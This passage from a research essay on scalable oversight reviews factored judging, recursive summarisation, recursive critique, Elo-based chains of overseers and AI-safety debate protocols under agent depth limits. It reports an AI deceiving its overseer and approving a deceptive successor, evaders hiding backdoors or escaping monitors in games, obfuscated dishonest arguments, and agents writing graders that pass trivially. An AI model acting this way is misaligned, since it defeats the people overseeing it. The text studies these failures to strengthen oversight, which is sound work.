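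The pass rule helps explain why judges rejected most of the true claims, since any claim, true or false, fails if judges reject one of its steps. A depth-2 argument had 4.2 steps on average. If judges accept each sound step 80% of the time and their errors are independent, only 39% of true claims pass. Extra layers therefore make a judging tree stricter, but they make it more accurate only if the smaller steps are much easier to judge.

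Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one setting. In eight, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues to their age were scattered through the review and didn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal. An audit that never compares the login check with the payment code fails similarly, because each piece looks fine on its own.

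Ought wanted to try depth-5 trees and whole collections of books next. But it ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and later became a separate company. The inconclusive results may have contributed to that decision. They are weak evidence against amplification, because a few dozen people working in short stretches cannot show how the enormous trees that amplification assumes would perform.

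### GPT-3 and nested arithmetic

The research group EleutherAI ran an early test of task splitting with a language model, though the model did the task rather than judging work. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had to evaluate expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, either by answering directly or by rewriting the expression one operation at a time, starting from the innermost brackets.

| Levels of nesting | Step by step | Direct answer |
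|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

At one level, working in steps was about four times as accurate as answering directly, and at three levels it was about eleven times as accurate. If the risk of error had been the same at each level, accuracy would have fallen from 66% at one level to 44% at two and 29% at three. It fell faster because the steps got harder. At three levels, 46% of the outputs were malformed, often because the model had lost track of the brackets.

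All of this took place in a single context, so the recursion depth was 0. EleutherAI also ran a branching version with separate calls, in which each function calls the one below it twice. Accuracy at successive levels was 22%, 5.7% and 0.9%, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and zero for direct answers. Both calls have to be right, so if errors were independent, the success rate at each level would be at most the square of the rate at the level below, falling from 22% to 4.8% and from 5.7% to 0.3%. The measured decline was almost that steep. EleutherAI's published sample prompt for this test contains wrong arithmetic (it turns 4 × 5 + 4 × 8 into 23 + 26), which may have lowered the scores.

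Splitting did not improve GPT-3's performance on word problems. It scored between 21% and 22% on five-choice questions, where guessing gives 20%, whether or not its examples showed the steps. It had to work out which calculation a problem called for, and the examples often left that part out. Current models can easily do such arithmetic, so only the pattern of results is still of interest.

### Summaries of books the judge has not read

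Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied split judgement to a task of realistic size. They trained GPT-3 models to summarise novels of over 100,000 words, although the models could read only 2,048 tokens at once. A fixed program cuts the book into passages. The model summarises each passage, then summarises groups of those summaries, and so on until only one summary is left. Wu and colleagues call the number of a layer, counting upwards from the passages, its height.

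| Height | Input to each call | Calls per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The remaining summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

The typical tree has a recursion depth of 3. Each call also receives earlier summaries from its own layer to help the model follow the plot.

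Human labelers supervise one call at a time. They read its input, either a passage or a set of summaries, and choose the better of two summaries the model wrote. Training rewards the model for writing the kind of summary they prefer. Three such comparisons take 10 to 15 minutes. Reading a whole book took a labeler more than 12 hours, and writing a summary took another hour, so supervising whole books directly would have taken over 50 times as long for each example.

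The labelers save this time because they don't look at the book. Above height 0, they compare a summary only with the summaries below it. If a passage summary names the wrong murderer, a summary at height 1 that repeats the mistake can still get full marks. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text when their input was confusing, and thought this might reduce the build-up of errors. They didn't try it because the models had short contexts and it would have meant more work for labelers.

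For the final test, labelers read 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's average was far below the human average. Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks in the tree, so a company that judged only individual nodes would overestimate the quality of the final result.

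Some errors began in the lowest-level summaries. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning a dance, but the passage alone didn't make this clear, so the model reported a marriage proposal. Other errors came from omissions. Small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they are a main theme of the book, and no labeler would have marked down a single summary for omitting one.

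Human feedback also became less useful towards the top of the tree. Labelers agreed less often when the summaries they received were less coherent. Training on only one height-1 task per book and the passages beneath it worked about as well as training on the full tree. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. However, more training on passages tended to improve the summaries one layer up.

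The top layer also discarded useful information. Another model answered questions about a story better when given the summaries one layer below the root than when given the final summary. This is not surprising, because the lower summaries are longer combined, but it suggests that an overseer should read at least one layer down before trusting the root's report.

### Critiques of critiques

An overseer can judge what others have said about the material instead of dividing it up. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, start from the common view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A critique also has to be produced, so checking a critique might be easier still.

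For a question Q, two people or models write responses R₁ and R₂. A critic reads both and gives an answer, C¹(Q, R₁, R₂). A second-order critic also reads two of these critiques:

C²(Q, R₁, R₂, C¹₁, C¹₂)

At each further order, a critic reads two critiques from the order below and everything before them. An answer of order n takes 2n + 1 pieces of work, or 3, 5 and 7 for the first three orders. A full tree with two children per node would take 3, 7 and 15. Deeper review takes little extra work because all the critics share the same two responses.

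Wen and colleagues tested recursive critique on 32 university graduates, using 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five Chinese exams. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for responses to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% for third-order critiques. In English, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67% across the same stages.

Part of this gain comes from having more people work on each question. In mathematics, a majority vote among responses was right 82% of the time when it used as much work as a second-order critique. Across the five exams, second-order critiques beat these majority votes among responses by 2 to 9 percentage points, but they beat a vote among first-order critiques by only 0 to 4. Wen and colleagues tried third-order critiques on only two of the exams, where they got two and four more questions right out of 64.

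In the more important test, people judged AI models' work on harder questions, where the models did better than people working alone. The models wrote the responses and all the critiques except the last, which a person wrote.

| Exam and model | Person alone | Judging responses | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
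| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

On average, people were right 62% of the time at the first order and 64% at the second and third. They could have reached much of this accuracy by copying the model, so their improvement on the AI output they were judging is more informative. They improved on it by about 5 points at the first and second orders and 2 at the third. Wen and colleagues read their results as encouraging for recursion, but for people judging AI, the data support two orders more strongly than three.

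The experiment also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. An overseer would worry most about the ones it always got wrong.

When models judged their own work, critiques of any order rarely beat the original responses. Given one right and one wrong response, Qwen2.5-14B ended up with the right answer 56% of the time at the first two orders of critique and 52% at the third. When both responses were wrong, it reached the right answer less than 2% of the time. These models are small and old, and current ones probably critique better.

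Work from 2026 suggests that newer models still don't always write good critiques. In *Counsel* (2026), people graded the criticisms that model judges made of AI agents. When gpt-oss-120b was set to reason at length, its critique precision was 60% on data-analysis code and 58% on simulated customer service, so a sizeable share of its criticisms did not hold up. *RAudit* (2026) had GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 grade the same answers to 1,000 questions about cause and effect. Whether critiques seemed to help the answering models depended heavily on which judge did the grading.

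People who read the same critique may also make the same mistakes. In a very small trial from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading one AI-written critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four could have agreed because the critique informed them or merely because it anchored them, in which case a vote among them adds little.

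### Chains of stronger overseers

In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next model. Engels, Baek and colleagues calculated how many steps such a chain should have (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025). A scaffold's depth limit does not restrict the length of this chain, just as it does not restrict the number of rounds of amplification.

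They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model trying to evade it, and they rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. An overseer rated G beats an evader rated H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Each model has one rating for overseeing and another for evading, and both depend on its general ability. An overseer wins half the time against an evader with an equal rating, and one game in eleven if it is rated 400 points lower. In the theory, a rating is flat until the model is able enough to play, then rises linearly with ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps.

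The product law applies to the chain, because every step has to succeed. Suppose both ratings rise point for point with general ability. Let g be the total gap in ability that the chain has to cover, and a the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides are equally able. Dividing the gap into n equal steps gives

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]^n.

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives:

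| Steps | a = 800 | a = 400 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 85% | 23% | Below 0.01% |
| 20 | 78% | 9% | Below 0.01% |

Each added step makes the others easier but is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that, for a gap of g points, the best number of steps approaches g × ln(10)/400, or about one for every 174 points, when the game strongly favours the overseer. When the game favours neither side at equal ability, a single step is best, though it will probably fail.

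The researchers measured ratings in four games and used them to estimate the chance of overseeing a model 400 points stronger with the best number of steps:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer, and the estimate is 13.5%.
- In debate, a judge decides between two arguing models. The estimate is 51.7%, but a judge who picks at random is right half the time.
- In a coding game, the overseer looks for a backdoor that the other model has hidden in a program. The estimate is 10.0%.
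- In a wargame, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping, and the estimate is 9.4%.

In Mafia, debate and the wargame, the best number of steps rises with the capability gap. In the backdoor game, two steps are best for medium gaps, but one step is best again against much stronger models, because general ability helps models plant working backdoors more than it helps them find them.

The models only played games with one step. The estimates for chains assume that steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues note that real steps may not be. A model that deceives its first overseer and then becomes the trusted overseer may deliberately approve a deceptive successor. The games were also simplified, and the models that tried to evade oversight were following prompts that told them to cheat. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real systems, but the trade-off between making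 steps easier and adding more of them applies to any chain that fails when one step fails.

### How deep judging can usefully go

On this evidence, a depth limit of 3 would allow nearly all the layers of review that experiments have shown to help people judge. In Ought's experiments, two layers did no better than one, and a third order of critique added nothing on average when people judged AI. The book trees needed three layers only because GPT-3 could read so little at once. Two hundred passages of 600 tokens make 120,000 tokens, which would fit into GPT-5's context window.

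Further layers help only if the pieces keep getting easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) leaves open how often this happens in AI safety research. One of its examples is judging how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about this no matter how finely the rest of the work is divided, and a wrong answer can invalidate the whole safety assessment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly points out that the evidence for judging work step by step comes mainly from mathematics and code, while steps in open-ended agent work often have no checkable answer.

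The experiments also used short texts, so they can't show that shallow review is enough for large tasks. A film review has 5,000 characters, whereas the audit covers 4.2 million tokens. Reviewers can use fewer agents by following only the disputed branch, as Ought's two experts did. In the audit tree of depth 4, this takes five agents, one at each level, instead of 121, but it doesn't reduce the depth. With a depth limit of 1, the reviewers would have to stop at a piece of code 1.4 million tokens long, which is too much for a person to read and five times what fits into GPT-5's context.

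## What shallow limits do to debate and recursive review

A shallow limit can stop reviewers from narrowing an audit down to one disputed piece of code only if each reviewer has to start the next one. In a debate, two agents can do the same narrowing by taking turns, without starting other agents. Whether a shallow limit weakens oversight therefore depends on whether the scheme relies on nested agents or on turns.

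### Execution, review and training

Depth can come from the agents that do the work (the execution tree), the agents that check it (the review tree), or repeated rounds of training. A product's depth limit always restricts the execution tree. With a limit of 1, the payments agent in the audit has to read all its code alone.

The limit restricts review when the reviewers are subagents. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each finding. If the root starts the reviewer, the verifiers are at depth 2, so a limit of 1 rules them out. With the default limit of 3, the payments agent could still start such a reviewer. The refunds agent, one layer further down, could also start a reviewer, but that reviewer could not start verifiers and would have to check its own findings. Reviewers use the same layers as the agents doing the work,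 so if an audit uses all three layers to read code, its lowest agents cannot start reviewers.

However, reviewers don't have to be part of the tree. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a scaffold that passes the finished work to a separate critic model with a fresh context. A developer could run such a critic as a new root with its own full set of layers.

Training can leave a model unprepared for nested review, even though the limit does not restrict training rounds. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training runs in which a coding agent could give one bounded piece of work to a child agent that could not delegate further. A model that learned to delegate only from such runs would have no practice as a reviewer with its own verifiers.

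### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on questions that a human judge could not answer alone:

1. Two models, here called Alice and Bob, receive a question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most that was true and useful.
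4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything that matters about the two places. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

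Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A debater wins by exposing a single flaw, however many other points the opponent made, which greatly helps the honest side. Irving and colleagues tested a very simple version in which a classifier identified handwritten digits from a few pixels of each image. When two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The classifier could not be persuaded by arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about human judges.

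In the audit, Alice might claim that nobody can make a payment without permission. She supports this with three subclaims, that the login code, the payment code and the upload code are each safe. Bob picks the subclaim he thinks is false, and Alice splits that one into further subclaims. If each claim has q subclaims and the tree has depth d, the debate reaches a single piece of code after d rounds, whereas checking every piece takes q^d checks. For q = 3 and d = 4, the debate takes four rounds, compared with 81 checks. Alice states 12 of the tree's 120 subclaims, and the judge examines one piece of code.

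Alice also has to defend the step from the parts to the whole. The login and payment code might each look safe while a weak login check makes a payment function dangerous. In HCH, it's possible that nobody would think to ask about this combination. Bob has a reason to look for it, since he wins if he finds it, but he still has to think of it.

The four rounds need only one layer of subagents. The root can start Alice and Bob as its children and pass each one's statements to the other. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which a lead agent keeps a verifier's ID so it can ask follow-up questions. A debate of 100 rounds would also fit under a depth limit of 1, though a step limit or a full context might end it early.

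A depth limit can still make the debaters worse. To choose between three parts of 1.4 million tokens each, Bob needs some idea of where the flaw is. If he is at depth 1 and the limit is 1, he can't send subagents to look, so he has to search the code himself and take notes, or guess.

### What the number of rounds decides

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out which problems a judge could decide with the help of debate. They modelled the human judge as a polynomial-time program and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Without debate, the judge can decide the problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, such as proposing a solution, the judge can decide the problems in NP. Each further statement adds an alternation between "there is" and "for all", as each helper does in recursive reward modelling. With a fixed number n of statements, the judge can decide the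 problems in level n of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes contained in PSPACE. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE.

In theory, capping the number of rounds in a debate reduces capability more than capping recursion depth. One layer of subagents is enough to reach PSPACE, but a debate capped at three statements reaches only the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. This comparison assumes that the levels of the hierarchy differ, which most researchers expect but nobody has proved.

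The number of rounds that a question needs can be quite small. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting all the primes up to some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, Bob says which half she has got wrong, and they repeat this until one number is left, which the judge can test. For a range of 10^30 numbers, this takes about 100 rounds. Alice could use fewer rounds by dividing the range into more parts each time:

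| Rounds | Parts per round | Counts Alice has to state |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 10 billion | 30 billion |

Having fewer rounds means handling more subclaims in each one. That is manageable when going from 100 rounds to ten, but not when going to three. The 81 pieces of the audit are easy to cover in four rounds with three subclaims each, two rounds with nine each, or one round with 81.

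People may have trouble following long debates. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-statement debate in which the judge understands only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory that is enough to judge the debate, just as an amateur can check that each move in a Go game is legal and then count the score. But they expect real people restricted in this way to make more mistakes.

A debate with too few rounds to settle a question should end without a verdict rather than with a wrong one. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits that a question is too hard and can defend the admission. In a debate about a game of Go with a limit of 100 moves, Alice might claim that the game will last longer than that, and then try to prolong it. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her claim was wrong. After three rounds of debate about the audit, the disputed piece still has 156,000 tokens,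 and a judge who can't read that much should not accept Alice's claim. It is difficult to allow such admissions without making them so easy that debaters use them for every hard question.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The results for PSPACE assume that Bob can always tell which subclaim is false. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to see that the claim is false. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and hers into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob has to pick an interval that contains one, but no published method finds factors of such large numbers quickly. Alice doesn't know where they are either. Bob has to guess, and the debate almost always ends at an interval where Alice happens to be right.

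Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It first looked like a special case from cryptography, but it also appeared when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater seemed able to construct such an argument for every question in the experiment. Honest arguments can be long and complicated too, so they look much the same to the judge. In both cases, almost any step the judge checks is correct, one debater trusts the whole argument, and the other is sure it contains a mistake somewhere.

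Extra depth gives a dishonest debater more places to hide a flaw. If one of the audit's 81 pieces is unsafe and Bob has no idea which, he finds it in one debate out of 81. But each piece is 52,000 tokens, which is too long for most human judges. Reducing the pieces to about 200 tokens takes nine rounds, and Bob, still guessing, then finds the unsafe piece in one debate out of 19,683.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A split can include subquestions that the model can't answer, and the overseer may be unable to tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree.

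### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She scores if she has the direction right, and scores more the further off Bob was. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

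Suppose the code is safe, but Bob gives Alice's main claim a probability of 20% and each of her three subclaims 95%. If the subclaims are independent, all three hold with probability 86%, so Alice can score by saying that 20% was too low. To avoid this, Bob has to lower his probabilities for the subclaims. He then faces the same problem in each later round until the judge's verdict shows that he was wrong.

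If the code is unsafe and Alice has hidden the flaw from both of them, Bob can doubt each subclaim equally. If one of three subclaims is false, he gives each a two-thirds probability of being true. Alice can only guess which of these probabilities is too high, so she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth.

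The drawback is that Bob can also spread his doubt over an honest argument. If he gives each of the audit's 81 pieces a 98% chance of being safe, his probability that all of them are safe is only 19%. If the judge then finds that a piece is safe, Bob's estimate for it was off by just two percentage points. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, in which small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the main claim. They measure this effect with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A July 2026 revision of their paper corrects a mistake in the original definition.

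An unstable argument fails even if it is true, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good work. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should provide many overlapping tests, so that her case survives doubts about any one of them. She also has to know the right answer to every subclaim that comes up, so splitting a claim into parts she can't answer doesn't help her.

Adding rounds raises both the precision Bob needs and the bound on his computation. An honest Alice with a stable argument is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4, this is 1/16 for one round and 1/1,024 for four. A dishonest Alice must earn less than that, so Bob's probabilities have to be more precise when there are more rounds. The bound on his computation grows with the square of the required precision and the square of the number of rounds, so going from one round to four multiplies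 it by about 65,000.

Making the tree wider instead is far worse. For q subclaims, the same bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 10^73 for 81, so replacing the four rounds with a single round of 81 subclaims would make the guarantee worthless in practice. A product's depth limit is no reason to do this, since the rounds don't have to be nested agents.

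### Which claims are cheap to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the probabilities with random checks. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is, meaning how easily a few false subclaims could overturn the main claim. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most, and the debate continues until the judge can decide.

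In one of their examples, a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If she is lying about the majority, at least a sixth of all papers don't say what she claims. That is at least a quarter of her list, so checking one listed paper at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one overturns the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it.

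The sensitivity here is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. One debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For a tree with three subclaims per claim and four rounds, the results are:

| Alice's claim holds if | ρ | Chance that one debate exposes a lie | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three subclaims are true | 3 | 1 in 81 | 242 |
| Any two are true | 1.5 | 1 in 5 | 14 |
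| Any one is true | 1 | Certain | 1 |

The claim "no flaws found" belongs in the first row because one unsafe piece makes it false. Random debates would need 242 verdicts from the judge to check it, while checking every piece once takes 81. The opposite claim, that the code contains a flaw, belongs in the last row because Alice can point to the flaw, so one debate is enough to decide it.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if asking the judge is the only way to learn whether a piece is safe. For the first row, being right 95% of the time takes at least 73 checks out of 81. The limit does not apply if Bob can recognise the unsafe piece himself, which was the hope behind the original form of debate. In the audit, debate therefore saves a lot of the judge's time only when Bob is good at finding flaws.

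The new protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other one does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to adapt his strategy to Alice's, and it works only on average over many questions. The new protocol also works with wide splits. With 99 papers at every step and ρ = 4, a tree of depth 4 has 96 million lowest claims, but 1/ρ^d is still 1 in 256. Each extra round makes a lie four times harder to catch, so a shallow, wide tree is better as long as the lowest claims are simple enough for the judge.

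These results are theoretical. The proofs assume the judge's verdict on a small piece is correct, and they don't show that useful arguments about code or an AI system's behaviour are usually stable. Li and colleagues note that experiments with language models have found some benefit from debate for weaker judges, but these experiments don't measure how the benefit changes with the number of rounds.

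### A longer transcript

Alice can avoid most of the rounds by writing out her entire argument before Bob replies. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge has to read in this case. For a computation with a million simple steps, it is 23 bits: 20 to identify the step Bob chose, one for Alice's result at that step and two for its inputs. If the debaters instead worked down through a computation of the same size with 1,000 layers, the judge would read about 1,000 bits.

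In return, Alice has to do more work, since she must write down all million steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes an earlier protocol that avoids recursion in a similar way. The paper on prover-estimator debate points out that, for a large change to a program, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long to write out in a form a human can judge.

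A complete transcript helps someone inspecting the work. Alice commits to every step before she knows which one Bob will attack, and a reviewer can return to any step later because none is lost in a summary. One design in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* gives the critic this kind of full record of the agent's run, along with the finished changes.

But a reviewer can use such a record only if they know where to look. An explanation as long as the audited code itself would be far too long for GPT-5's context window. The work may also get worse when one agent does it all in a single transcript, as happened in Yang and colleagues' experiment with Go positions. A developer who gives up nested agents to get a complete record may therefore get a record with more mistakes.

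### More reviewers side by side

With a depth limit of 1, the root can do part of what a nested reviewer would do by starting a reviewer and then starting a verifier for each finding the reviewer returns. If there are 30 findings and each verifier's report is 2,000 tokens, the root has to read 60,000 tokens. A nested reviewer would read these reports itself and return a single summary. In Claude Code, ten of the 30 verifiers would also have to wait, because only 20 subagents can run at once by default.

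The flat arrangement makes inspection easier in one way, because the root sees every verifier's report first-hand. With nested reviewers in Claude Code's terminal, the user receives only the top-level subagent's summary. While the agents are running, the user can open any of them from a panel that shows them as a tree. When a background subagent finishes successfully, its row disappears, but the user can still open its transcript from the task list for another 30 seconds. This is little help to someone who reads the summary ten minutes later and wants to know why a verifier dismissed a finding. Liu's text games also give some reason to prefer first-hand reports.

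However, the flat arrangement can make reviewers less independent. In one version of *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, the lead agent plans and writes the program alone and uses subagents only to verify it. It gives each verifier a different way to look for faults, such as checking for missing or oversimplified features, and tells it what evidence to return. If the lead has misunderstood a requirement, it may leave that requirement out of every assignment. The lead can reduce this risk without adding another layer of agents by using an extra pass in which a reviewer receives the original request and decides what to verify.

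Widening the tree also stops working at some point. If the root starts verifiers for all 81 pieces of the audit, and each reports several findings that need their own verifiers, hundreds of reports end up in the root's context. The root then has to skim them or have another agent summarise them, which brings back the information loss the flat tree avoided.

### Depth moved into training

Debate was meant mainly for training. Irving and colleagues write that once the models are trained, a user can take their answers without running the debate. A product with a depth limit of 0 could therefore still benefit from long debates held during training. The same is true of amplification, where distillation trains the model to produce directly the answers that the layers of decomposition would give.

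A reviewer loses the most under this approach. After distillation, the user of the audit gets an answer such as "the refund code is safe", without subclaims, reports from lower agents or an opponent's objections. The reviewer can start a new debate about the answer, but Alice constructs her argument in that debate afterwards, for the judge. The model may instead have reached its answer through patterns it learned from many examples and can't explain in steps.

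Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also expect people to judge only some of the training debates, with a model of the human judge deciding the rest. They describe how the debaters could get worse at exposing lies. If both become honest, neither gets practice at spotting dishonest arguments, and a model that starts lying again could win for a while. A developer would notice this only by continuing to test the debaters with false claims.

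Irving and colleagues accept that models trained with debate may be weaker than others, partly because answers nobody can explain may be too risky to use anyway. On that view, a developer who moves depth into training should keep the ability to run the debate again when the stakes are high. A depth limit of 1 allows this.

### Tests inside the execution tree

A separate review tree may be unnecessary if each agent checks the work it receives. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. B is responsible for verifying C's result, and A for verifying B's. In a larger tree, each parent verifies its children's results, so review adds no layers beyond those already used for execution.

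For this to work, every subtask must have a result that somebody can test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore proposes "contract-first decomposition". *DelegateEval* (2026) explains that under this approach, an agent should keep splitting any subtask whose result is too subjective or complex to verify, until an automated test, a formal proof or another suitable method can show that each part is done.

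Some systems already work roughly like this. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), a child's changes to a program become part of the project only if its parent accepts them. The parent reviews compiler messages, test results, evidence that the parts work together, and whether the child stayed within its task, and it can send the work back. In *Eureka*, Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) attach explicit acceptance conditions to the parts of a long task. Their system completed all 170 recursive test tasks, issued 3,948 acceptance certificates, and never accepted a result without one. This shows that the system follows its own rule, but how reliable a certificate is depends on the test behind it.

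In this arrangement, a depth limit leaves the dedicated reviewers in place but can stop the splitting before the subtasks become testable. For example, "Find out whether the refund code is safe" has no obvious test, but it can be split into subtasks that do, such as "Find out whether this function refuses a refund to a user who is not logged in." If the agent that receives the first task is at the depth limit, it can still split the task in its own context and run the second test itself, but it can't give the test to an agent that hasn't already formed an opinion about the code.

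The approach is weakest when the checker is not independent of the work it checks. *K2-Horizon* warns that passing the tests becomes deceptively easy when the same agent writes the task environment and the grader. Its developers had to screen out graders that only checked whether certain files existed, searched for the text of the known solution, or ignored the result of the test program. Even with automated tests, they needed to add a separate model that reads each grader's code and execution record and confirms that the grader gives different results before and after the fix.

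Passing responsibility up the chain also limits what the root can inspect. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, A has no direct agreement with C and can't verify C's work itself, so it has to rely on B's proof that the work passed. If B's test was too weak, A can't tell unless it can open C's results. If the scaffold saved every node's tests and their output, the root could rerun any test without adding a layer.

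The saved tests cannot show whether they cover everything that matters. In the audit, each function can pass its own tests while the weak login check still lets an attacker reach the payment code. The root needs a reviewer that starts from the company's original question rather than the list of tests. With a depth limit of 1, that reviewer cannot delegate any of the search for the missing case.
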